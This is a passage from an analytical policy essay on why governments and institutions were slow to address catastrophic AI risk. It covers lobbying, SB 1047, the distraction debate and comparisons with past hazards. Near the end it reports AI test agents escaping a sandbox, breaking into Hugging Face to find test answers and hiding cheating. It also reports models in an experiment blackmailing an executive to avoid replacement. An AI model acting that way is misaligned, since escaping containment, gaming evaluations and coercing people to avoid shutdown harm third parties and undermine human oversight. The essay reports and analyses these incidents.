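The collapse of FTX is the best natural experiment for testing this view. Its fund had promised money to some AI safety groups and not to others, and the money stopped suddenly for reasons unrelated to their work. A researcher could compare what governments and other foundations gave to the two sets of groups over the next few years. ChatGPT's release in the same month may also have changed giving, but it affected both sets. If outside funders replaced most of the lost money, FTX had probably been crowding them out, and if they didn't, its grants mostly added to total funding. The researcher would have to separate out Open Philanthropy's rescue grants, which would otherwise look like a response from outsiders.

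Internal records would help test this view for the earlier years. Agencies such as the NSF keep rejected proposals and the memos in which officials justify their budgets, and foundations keep board minutes. If an official or board member wrote in 2018 that Open Philanthropy was already funding enough work on AI risk, that would be direct evidence of crowding-out.

Researchers could test the effect of reputation by sending programme officers at large foundations the same proposal on loss of control, with one version naming Open Philanthropy as an existing funder, another naming the NSF and a third naming nobody. If officers rated the first version lowest, researchers could add a version naming an equally rich donor with no link to effective altruism, to find out whether officers were avoiding the movement or just leaving the funding to a wealthy donor.

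## The view that industry influence and competing harms kept the issue off the agenda

AI companies had far more money at stake than any foundation, and critics blame them for the delay in two opposite ways. Some say the companies lobbied against rules and kept officials uninformed about the danger. Others say the companies promoted talk of human extinction to distract officials from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions, surveillance and lost jobs.

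### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $37 million on lobbying the US federal government from January 2024 to September 2026, roughly half of it in 2026, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals cover all the companies' lobbying, including on taxes, chip exports and government contracts, so they don't show how much of the money concerned catastrophic risk.

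Some companies lobbied privately for weaker regulation than they called for in public. In *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used documents to show that OpenAI had pressed European officials to weaken the AI Act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails.

The best evidence that companies kept officials uninformed is the agreement not to criticise OpenAI that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), whistleblower laws gave AI companies' staff little help because they mainly protect people who report illegal activity, and much of what worried the staff was legal. But agreements like OpenAI's could hide only what was happening inside a company. The argument that people might lose control of AI was public, and the companies' own leaders repeated it to senators.

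The industry began to spend heavily on politics in late 2024, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). AI companies, executives and investors then gave more than $180 million to industry-linked political groups ahead of the 2026 elections. Many of these groups are super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

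The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Anthropic backs a rival network, Public First, which calls for stronger safeguards.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a June 2026 Democratic primary for Congress. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, and Leading the Future's spending may have contributed, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

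After that, the groups mostly avoided close races. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest effort in such a race, $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, failed. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

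The head of the Alliance for Secure AI told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". In the Bores race, however, the side that wanted more regulation spent nearly twice as much as its opponents. Election results can't show the whole effect of the money, because a legislator who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores might have decided not to sponsor an AI bill, and that decision would leave no record.

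### The contest over California's SB 1047

The best-documented fight over a law on catastrophic risk took place in California in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 that February. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether such a model could help someone cause mass deaths or attack critical infrastructure, take reasonable steps to prevent this, and be able to shut the model down while it was in their possession. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers.

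California's state Senate passed Senator Scott Wiener's AI bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. Meta and Google then sent letters criticizing it, and more than 130 start-up founders warned that its vague language could "kill California tech". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that the bill would weaken America's lead in AI. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, called it "based on science fiction fantasies", according to Pluribus News. The Assembly still passed it by 49 votes to 15 in August (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*).

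The opponents' best argument concerned open models, which anyone can download and adapt. If developers were liable for what other people did with a published model, they might stop publishing, and small companies and researchers would lose free tools. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while the prominent Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li opposed it.

The companies took different positions, as Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* describes. The table lists each company's position beside what one of its senior figures had said about extinction.

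| Company | What a senior figure had said about extinction | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman signed the 2023 extinction statement | Opposed |
| Google | Demis Hassabis signed it | Opposed |
| Meta | Yann LeCun called such warnings ridiculous | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei signed it | Supported, after amendments |
| xAI | Elon Musk had called AI probably our biggest existential threat | Supported |

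Leaders of four of the five companies had warned of extinction from AI, but those four companies split evenly over a bill meant to prevent catastrophes. The Nation (2024) called opposition from such companies a "mask-off moment". But a company could oppose a law that would immediately cost it money whether or not its leaders' warnings were sincere.

Some politicians opposed the bill because they thought present harms should come first. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, complained in a letter that it was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also objected that reliable tests for dangerous capabilities did not yet exist. She and seven other California members of Congress then wrote to the governor,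 Gavin Newsom.

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Senator Wiener replied that his bill dealt with tangible dangers such as engineered pathogens and attacks on the power grid. He explained that California's legislature considers bills one at a time, and he listed nine others on deepfakes, discrimination and similar harms. Several of the companies that opposed SB 1047 also opposed some or all of those nine bills.

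Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings (Newsom, 2024). He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also noted that the state had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which gave him a reason to listen to them even if nobody had lobbied him.

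Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a weaker replacement, SB 53. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, its sponsors had dropped the shutdown requirement. If lobbying caused the veto, it delayed California's law by a year and removed one of its strongest requirements. But it did not keep the subject off the agenda, and Newsom wrote that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI.

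### What lobbying cannot explain

Lobbying explains why bills stalled after 2023 much better than it explains why institutions were silent before 2015. OpenAI was not founded until December 2015, and Anthropic not until 2021. Before 2015, no legislature was considering a bill on losing control of AI, so there was little to lobby against.

Companies can also influence governments through experts. Eric Horvitz, who organised the 2009 Asilomar panel, worked at Microsoft, and many of the researchers whom officials consulted worked in industry. But academics outside industry were just as sceptical at the time.

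Even after 2023, high lobbying spending alongside stalled bills does not prove that the spending stopped them, because companies spend most when they expect legislators to act. The three companies spent 23 percent more on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, when warnings from insiders made regulation look more likely.

### The case that extinction talk served the companies

The opposite accusation comes mainly from people who work on present harms. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) begins with cigarette executives, who agreed in 1953 to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives are doing something new by claiming that their products could one day wipe out civilisation, when even the nuclear industry always played down its worst accidents. In his view, this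 claim makes documented problems look small and suggests that only the makers can control the technology.

Kayser-Bril, who works for the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the timing supports his view. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating rules on discrimination and other proven harms. That September, Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. He thinks executives simply noticed how well the extinction story worked, and considers a secret plan unlikely.

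His history has gaps. He writes that until a few years ago policymakers took AI risk to mean only proven harms, but the White House council discussed fears of superintelligence in 2016 and set them aside. He also says that executives called for a pause in March 2023 and then did not pause, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not signed the letter calling for it.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that calling extinction a global priority, whatever the motive, must take attention from surveillance, disinformation and the effect of AI on workers. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, and people copy one another in deciding what to worry about. They also argue that rules written for a superintelligence may fit present problems badly. Restricting open models, for example, might make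 it harder to inspect AI systems or to prevent monopolies.

They accept that extinction is possible but consider it very unlikely, because AI depends on people for power, chips and repairs, and a fully automated economy would take so long to build that people could intervene along the way. They want some research on the danger to continue.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, both complained that speculative predictions were crowding out current problems. If the industry's strategy was to promote talk of extinction, these two executives were working against it.

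### Why some scholars and campaigners resisted the subject

On the day of the 2023 extinction statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the industry leaders who signed the statement had proposed rules that would "further cement their power". The three thought people misusing AI were a more likely danger than AI acting alone. They added that signatories who believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres.

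Müller and Spielkamp explain AlgorithmWatch's priorities in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They take long-term risks seriously, but reject calculations that multiply a small chance of extinction by countless future lives, because the result will always outweigh any present violation of rights. They also argue that worrying about extinction suits companies because it costs investors nothing today. In their view, profits will continue if AI stays controllable and won't matter if it doesn't.

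Groups like this know how to campaign for technology laws, but they had reason to think that campaigning about extinction would help the companies they were trying to restrain. Governments therefore heard fewer calls for rules on loss of control from the organisations that usually press for technology rules. This could have slowed the response even if talk of extinction distracted no one. Position papers show what campaigners thought, but not whether officials would have acted sooner with their support.

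### Testing the distraction claim on the public

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

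Participants in three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI's catastrophic risks, another about its present harms and the third about its benefits. A fourth group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall, and people in every group thought those harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

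In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found a rise of 0.11 points. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which is good reason to doubt the earlier drop.

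These ratings don't measure how warnings about extinction affect legislators' time. A participant can rate two dangers highly at once, but a committee that holds a hearing on one subject has one fewer for other subjects. Suppose a committee holds 20 hearings a year, four of them on AI's present harms. If two of those four go to warnings about extinction instead, present harms lose half their time. If the warnings lead the committee to hold eight hearings on AI, two of them about extinction, present harms gain two hearings and subjects unrelated to AI lose four. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, also concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding and regulatory attention.

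### Whether present harms lost ground in law

California seems to have passed more laws on AI's present harms after talk of extinction spread in 2023, which counts against the argument that such talk distracts legislators. Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on what he called "specific, known risks" in the 30 days before he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They judge the distraction argument largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs are likely. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.

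The number of laws passed doesn't show which harms they address. Many of California's new laws dealt with deepfakes and labelling. Wiener's list also included a bill that would have made companies assess automated decisions for discrimination, one of the critics' main concerns, but it never reached Newsom. Nobody can know how many more such laws would have passed if the news had not covered extinction risk.

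The strongest evidence for the claim that concern about extinction distracts from present harms comes from the European Union. The AI Act's duties on the most powerful models took effect before some of its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, which governments have delayed. But the law's original timetable already put the model rules first, and supporters of the delay cited costs to business and unfinished technical standards, not the danger of extinction.

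## Whether the response was slow compared with other dangers

The response to catastrophic AI risk needs a special explanation, such as lobbying, careers, mandates or elections, only if it was unusually slow. Governments take years to act on most new dangers. Four dangers that scientists raised between 1973 and 1980 are useful comparisons: damage to the ozone layer, recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different species), climate change and asteroids.

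In the table, an official study is one requested by a government or its national academy of sciences. A binding measure is a rule that somebody has to obey. Nobody causes asteroids, so for them it is a funded search. Laws and treaties are dated by the year they were agreed, even if they took effect later. The figures in brackets are years since the warning.

| Danger | First serious warning | First official study | First binding measure anywhere | First binding treaty |
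|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | 1974 | 1975 (1) | 1975, Oregon's ban on some spray cans (1) | 1987 (13) |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | 1974 (1) | 1976, US research guidelines (3) | None on laboratory research |
| Climate change | 1979 | 1979 (0) | 1990, Finland's carbon tax (11) | 1997 (18) |
| Asteroid impact | 1980 | 1981 (1) | 1998, NASA's search programme (18) | None |

### Ozone and recombinant DNA

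In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland reported in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, rise to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy up to 10,000 molecules of ozone, which shields people from the light that causes skin cancer. Few scientists publicly supported the warning, as Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) recount in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*. CFC makers bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning it, and a trade magazine suggested that Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents.

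Officials still moved quickly. A federal task force reported in June 1975, the same month Oregon became the first state to ban CFC sprays, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. The National Academy of Sciences concluded in September 1976 that rules would almost certainly be necessary but could wait two years while scientists learned more. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. Federal agencies began planning a phase-out within a month of the academy's report anyway, according to a contemporary account in the magazine Resources. In March 1978 they ordered an end to most CFC sprays.

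An international treaty took nine more years. Most of Europe kept using CFC sprays, and world CFC production began to climb again after a dip. In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had thinned severely every spring since at least 1981. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which aimed to halve CFC use by the end of the century.

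The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol relied mainly on models, which predicted that the world would lose about 10 percent of its ozone in less than 75 years if CFC releases kept growing by 3 percent a year. Albritton explains in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* that nobody cited the "ozone hole" as a reason for the protocol, because scientists had not yet agreed on what caused the hole. People often credit the hole for the protocol, and it may still have influenced politicians and voters.

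Scientists acted on the risks of recombinant DNA before the government did. In 1973 biologists put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some of their colleagues feared that such experiments could create new diseases. The National Academy of Sciences asked the biochemist Paul Berg for advice, and in July 1974 a group he led called on scientists to stop this work until they could assess the hazards. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone complied and calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

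About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975 to agree on how to resume recombinant DNA research safely, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in July 1976. The NIH didn't need a new law because it funded the vast majority of the research and could withhold its money. Within a few years the dangers turned out to be minimal. The biologists had responded quickly to something close to a false alarm, but doing so had done them little harm, and the guidelines included a way to relax the rules.

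### Asteroids and climate change

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and his colleagues proposed that an asteroid or comet had ended the age of the dinosaurs. NASA held a workshop on the hazard the next year, but little followed until Congress asked for a search plan in 1990, after an asteroid had passed close to the Earth. NASA proposed six telescopes, at about $50 million plus $10 million to $15 million a year, but nobody built them. Morrison, who had presented the plan to Congress in 1993, recalled in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2002) that it had very little support outside one House committee.

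In July 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter. *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, by Landis, Johnson and Fast, says this gave the search for near-Earth objects "significant impetus". That year the House science committee asked NASA to catalogue every large asteroid and comet that crosses the Earth's orbit, and NASA set up an office to do so in 1998. Using mostly refurbished telescopes, it had found 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre by the end of 2010.

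The first comprehensive official assessment of climate change was the Charney Report of 1979, according to the World Economic Forum's *Scientists predicted climate change 40 years ago, so why didn't we act* (2019). The report estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by about 3°C. Governments created a scientific panel, the IPCC, in 1988 and agreed a climate convention in 1992. The convention set no binding limits on emissions, which made it easier to adopt, according to IISD's *Global Climate Change Governance*. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits, but only for developed countries, and the United States never ratified it.

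### When the clock starts for AI

By the same rules, the first official study of catastrophic AI risk was probably the White House council's report of 2016, which considered fears of superintelligence briefly and set them aside. The first binding measure was the European Union's AI Act of 2024, and no treaty on loss of control exists. How slow this looks depends heavily on the starting date:

| Starting point | Years to first official study (2016) | Years to first binding measure (2024) | Comparison with the other four binding measures |
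|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Joy's essay, 2000 | 16 | 24 | Slower than all four |
| Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, 2014 | 2 | 10 | Slower than ozone and DNA, faster than climate change and asteroids |
| The extinction statement, 2023 | Already published | 1 | As fast as ozone |

Measuring the delay on AI from 2023 is too generous to institutions, because the argument had been in print for years and the White House had already considered it. Measuring from 2000 is harsh, since Joy wrote mostly about other technologies, and a fair comparison would then also use the earliest plausible warning for the other dangers. NASA's 1992 report on its search plan says that scientists roughly understood the asteroid hazard half a century earlier, when the astronomer Fletcher Watson estimated in 1941 how often impacts happen. The search programme came 57 years after that estimate. President Lyndon Johnson's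 science advisers warned about carbon dioxide in 1965, 25 years before Finland's carbon tax. Compared with these delays, AI's 24 years would be unremarkable.

A stricter standard would measure the delay on AI from the first warning that other scientists could test. Molina and Rowland named chemical reactions that other laboratories could test, but nobody could test Bostrom's claims in 2014. A 2025 experiment comes closer to meeting that standard. Anthropic put 16 leading models in a simulated company that planned to replace them, and most tried to blackmail the executive responsible, as Chatonsky (2026) describes in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* If that experiment counts as the first serious scientific warning, the first AI law came before it.

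The best single starting date is probably 2014, when the full argument became easy to find. That gives a delay of ten years, close to the average of about eight for the other four dangers. But these four are not a fair sample, because all of them eventually got a serious response, and many dangers go without one for much longer. For example, doctors warned about lead in petrol at a US government conference in 1925, but the government did not order a reduction until 1973.

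The number of years to the first binding measure also doesn't reflect how strict that measure was. Oregon banned the sale of a product, and the biologists stopped their experiments. AI laws require developers to test their models, reduce risks and report incidents, but none limits how capable a system a company may build. By that standard, 12 years have passed since 2014 without a comparable measure for AI.

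Chatonsky, an investor in AI companies, thinks the world takes climate change seriously and loss of control over AI hardly at all. But he compares forty years of climate policy with a much younger effort on AI. In 1991, twelve years after the Charney Report, there was a scientific panel on climate change, a few carbon taxes in northern Europe and no treaty. It is now twelve years since *Superintelligence* was published, and AI has a scientific panel, a few laws and no treaty on loss of control. Chatonsky mainly asked for a UN-sponsored scientific body on AI, and the UN's new panel published its first report five days after his essay.

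### What the fast cases had

The best clue to what makes governments act quickly comes from CFCs, which were restricted in spray cans much earlier than in refrigerators. The science was the same for both uses, but sprays had cheap substitutes. Manufacturers could switch to other gases or to pumps, and EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that American releases of CFCs from sprays fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, before the federal ban began. For refrigerants, experts estimated in 1987 that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to produce.

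Biologists also had a substitute. For riskier experiments, the NIH guidelines required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. AI has no substitute as convenient. A narrow system that predicts protein shapes may safely replace a general one in some research, but a company that wants software to do all of an employee's work can't use a system too limited to be dangerous.

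Restrictions were also easier when only a few organizations had to stop. Five companies made CFCs in the United States, and one agency paid for most recombinant DNA research, whereas almost everybody burns fossil fuels. AI had this advantage by 2023. *Taking control* (2023) pointed out that the necessary computing resources were still expensive and physically concentrated. In 2014, nobody could build a dangerous system, so a law against building one would not have stopped anyone.

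Even a small group has to be willing to act. Berg's letter led a whole field to pause in 1974, but no leading AI laboratory paused after the open letter of March 2023. The biologists lost some months of research, while an AI company that paused alone would have lost customers to its competitors. According to GCRI's *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*, success often depends on winning over the people who stand to lose. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, publicly supported international limits in 1986, a year before the treaty.

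Chemists could also measure how CFCs destroy ozone. By 1976 the Academy could estimate that releases at the 1973 rate would eventually remove between 2 and 20 percent of the ozone layer, most likely about 7 percent. For AI, governments had only experts' guesses. But measurement was neither necessary nor sufficient for a quick response. The biologists of 1974 acted without being able to say how likely a new disease was, and the Charney Report's estimate of warming did not lead to binding limits for 18 years.

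A visible sign of danger mattered most for asteroids, which posed a tiny annual risk and had what GCRI calls a high "giggle factor". *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that global institutions need a crisis to change in major ways, though it accepts that governments can sometimes act quickly, as with the Montreal Protocol. The first CFC bans and the DNA guidelines came without any visible damage. AI had no clear, visible sign of danger before the attack on Hugging Face in 2026, since ChatGPT showed what AI could do but not that people might lose control of it.

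*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success partly to financial help for developing countries. The fund that provided this help was created in 1990, so it can explain why every country eventually joined but not why the treaty came quickly. In 2014 AI lacked cheap substitutes, a measured mechanism, a visible sign and anyone in a position to stop, so a ten-year wait for the first law is about what one would expect from the other cases.

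### Whether calendar years are the right measure

A response to a danger can take an average number of years and still come too late. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues observed that climate change had taken decades to confront and warned that "for AI, decades could be too long".

Their own figures show how different the pace is. Spending on training the leading models was tripling every year, chips were becoming 1.4 times as cost-effective, and training methods 2.5 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these give

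3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5,

so the effective computing power behind the leading models grew more than tenfold a year and doubled about every three and a half months. CFC releases grew by about 10 percent a year before 1974 and doubled about every seven years. In the time that CFC releases took to double once, AI's effective computing power would double about 25 times. Computing power is not the same as danger, but a law that arrives three years late would face systems trained with about a thousand times as much of it.

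A delay is better judged by how much worse it makes the outcome than by how long it lasts. In 1976 the Academy found that waiting two years to halve CFC use would change the eventual loss of ozone by no more than a sixth of 1 percent and would cause perhaps fewer than five deaths a year a century later, though its models did not predict the Antarctic hole. Large asteroids hit Earth between once and several times per million years. At the lower rate, the chance of an impact during the 18-year delay was about 1 in 55,000.

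The same calculation for AI requires knowing when dangerous systems will arrive. If they arrive in 2030, there were 16 years to prepare after *Superintelligence* was published, and legislators took 10 of them to pass the first law. If they arrive in 2060, those 10 years are less than a quarter of the time available. Climate change allows some recovery from a late start, because temperatures rise by a few degrees over a century. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) compares this warming to a gradual rise of superintelligence and suggests that a late start on AI may be harder to recover from.

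The reply is that nobody could have known how fast AI would advance. An official who consulted experts in 2014 would have heard estimates of when human-level AI would arrive that were decades apart. Even in 2023, Bengio and his co-authors wrote that they did not know how long the missing capabilities would take to develop. It would be unfair to blame governments for not foreseeing in 2014 what leading researchers had also missed.

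Uncertainty about the pace of AI progress doesn't justify planning only for slow progress. Bengio and colleagues proposed rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches set milestones and relax if progress slows. A government can write such rules without forecasting when AI will reach the milestones, and the rules impose little burden if the milestones are far away. The White House council collected possible milestones from researchers in 2016 but did not attach rules to them.

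## Whether arguments, speakers or events changed minds

Institutions took up catastrophic AI risk in two bursts, in 2023 and 2026, although the full argument had been in print since 2014. A better argument, a more credible speaker or a visible event may have started each burst. Political scientists have studied events in particular, because disasters often come just before new laws.

### How an event opens a policy window

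The standard account comes from John Kingdon's book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that Kingdon divided policymaking into three "streams": the problems competing for officials' attention, the solutions people have already worked out, and politics, such as who holds power. A policy window is a brief chance to bring the three together. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who spend time and money trying to get their preferred solution through the window.

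A focusing event can open such a window. Kingdon used the term for a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or even a policymaker's personal experience, but Thomas Birkland (2018) considered this usage too broad. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes Birkland's narrower definition from 1997. On that definition, a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals possible future harm to a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

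The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress over oil pollution. School shootings also get much attention but seldom change American law, because each side uses the attention to promote its own explanation of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues add that a single event usually isn't enough to change policy. Opportunities for change tend to come after officials have met the same problem several times, and they pass when news coverage moves on.

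Part of the explanation is psychological. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) found in *Availability* that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. For instance, words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K as the third letter, so most participants wrongly thought they were more common. Nobody can recall an AI catastrophe, so people who judge this way will underrate the danger until they see something like one.

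People who learn about a risk from an event may later forget it. Justin Gallagher found in 2014 that Americans bought more flood insurance in the year after a local flood, but that the effect then faded. People in towns that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had also bought more, though the increase was about a third as large.

People also look to one another before they react. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Three quarters of the students who were alone reported it, but only one in ten did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Eliezer Yudkowsky used this experiment in 2017 to argue that AGI would have no "fire alarm", meaning no event that would make it socially acceptable for everyone to worry at once.

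### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack computer systems. The agents ran on its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and on a more capable, unreleased model. According to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), OpenAI had put them in a closed environment with limited internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers.

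Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with the models the company publishes. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own. It published a technical report on 26 August, and two independent research firms published their own reports the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

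The known damage was small, but nobody had told the agents to attack another company. They were pursuing an ordinary goal, a high test score, in a harmful way, much like the machine in Nick Bostrom's solar-system example. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) says that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the period investigators examined. Agents also concealed attempts to cheat.

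Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out in Fortune that the public knew about the incident only because the two companies chose to disclose it. No existing policy on advanced AI would have required them to report it, even to a government.

Similar incidents had apparently happened before. In *AIPolitics 25*, Saunders quotes an anonymous OpenAI employee who told *TIME* that models had "broken out of sandboxes [closed test environments] before". According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, Anthropic then checked its own records and found three similar incidents. So the main difference in July may have been that the public heard about it.

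The legal scholar Kate Klonick objected to the idea that AI had "gone rogue", arguing in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that self-serving hype was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. The UN's scientific panel partly supports her, since it found that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. But although poor security explains how the agents got out, it doesn't explain why they tried to.

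Congress reacted in two main stages, seven weeks apart. On 23 July, Baeza Garcia (2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*) reported a House bill that would let the government shut down risky models. On 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation post, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, citing recent warnings about existential risk (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Senators from both parties also demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*).

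Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, which Sam Altman declined to attend. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Hawley wanted companies to pay for damage their systems cause, and that senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead.

This timing suggests that Coxon's warning did more to change minds than the incident did, but Congress is usually away in August, and the technical reports appeared only at the end of that month. Coxon might also have had a smaller audience if the incident had not happened first.

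Some of the politicians who acted were already worried, so the incident gave them an opportunity but did not need to change their minds. Ted Lieu, who co-sponsored the kill-switch bill, had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Hawley had been working on AI rules with Richard Blumenthal since that year. Donald Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson still thought the fears were overblown.

### ChatGPT as a turning point

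ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and had a million users within five days. Software developers had been able to use a related model, GPT-3, since 2020, and few legislators had noticed. ChatGPT followed instructions better, but it was also free and easy to try, so an official who had never read Bostrom could watch it write a speech. If institutions had been following only the technical evidence, more of them should have reacted to GPT-3. The sentence about AGI in Britain's 2021 strategy suggests that a few officials were following that evidence.

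ChatGPT's release meets only part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden, and officials and the public learned of it at the same time, but it did not obviously harm any particular group. It does fit Kingdon's looser idea of a symbol that catches on. Events had played little part in American AI policy until then. The political scientist Daniel Schiff analysed 63 federal documents from 2016 to 2020 and found minimal attention to focusing events.

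An impressive machine does not always make people think of catastrophe. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in front of a huge television audience. Two days after the match, South Korea's government announced an AI research fund of about $860 million because it took AlphaGo as a sign that the country was falling behind. Many people saw ChatGPT the same way, but by 2022 the argument that such machines might be dangerous was much better known, and prominent scientists soon repeated it.

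### Four moments compared

The table shows which institutions moved to a higher level of response within a year of each moment. The levels are mention, study, stated policy, and binding duty or dedicated money. Institutions may have moved up even where the table lists "None known". The last column covers only the four and a half months to early December 2026.

| Institution | Book and letters, 2014–2015 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Expert statement, May 2023 | OpenAI incident, July 2026 |
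|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic disciplines | More computer scientists begin study | Economists begin study | None known | None known |
| United Nations | None known | Mention, then study | Mention, then study | None known |
| Legislatures and governments | None known | Britain: dedicated money | European Union: binding duty | United States: close to stated policy |
| Armed forces | None known | None known | None known | None known |
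| Churches | None known | None known | Vatican: possible mention | None known |

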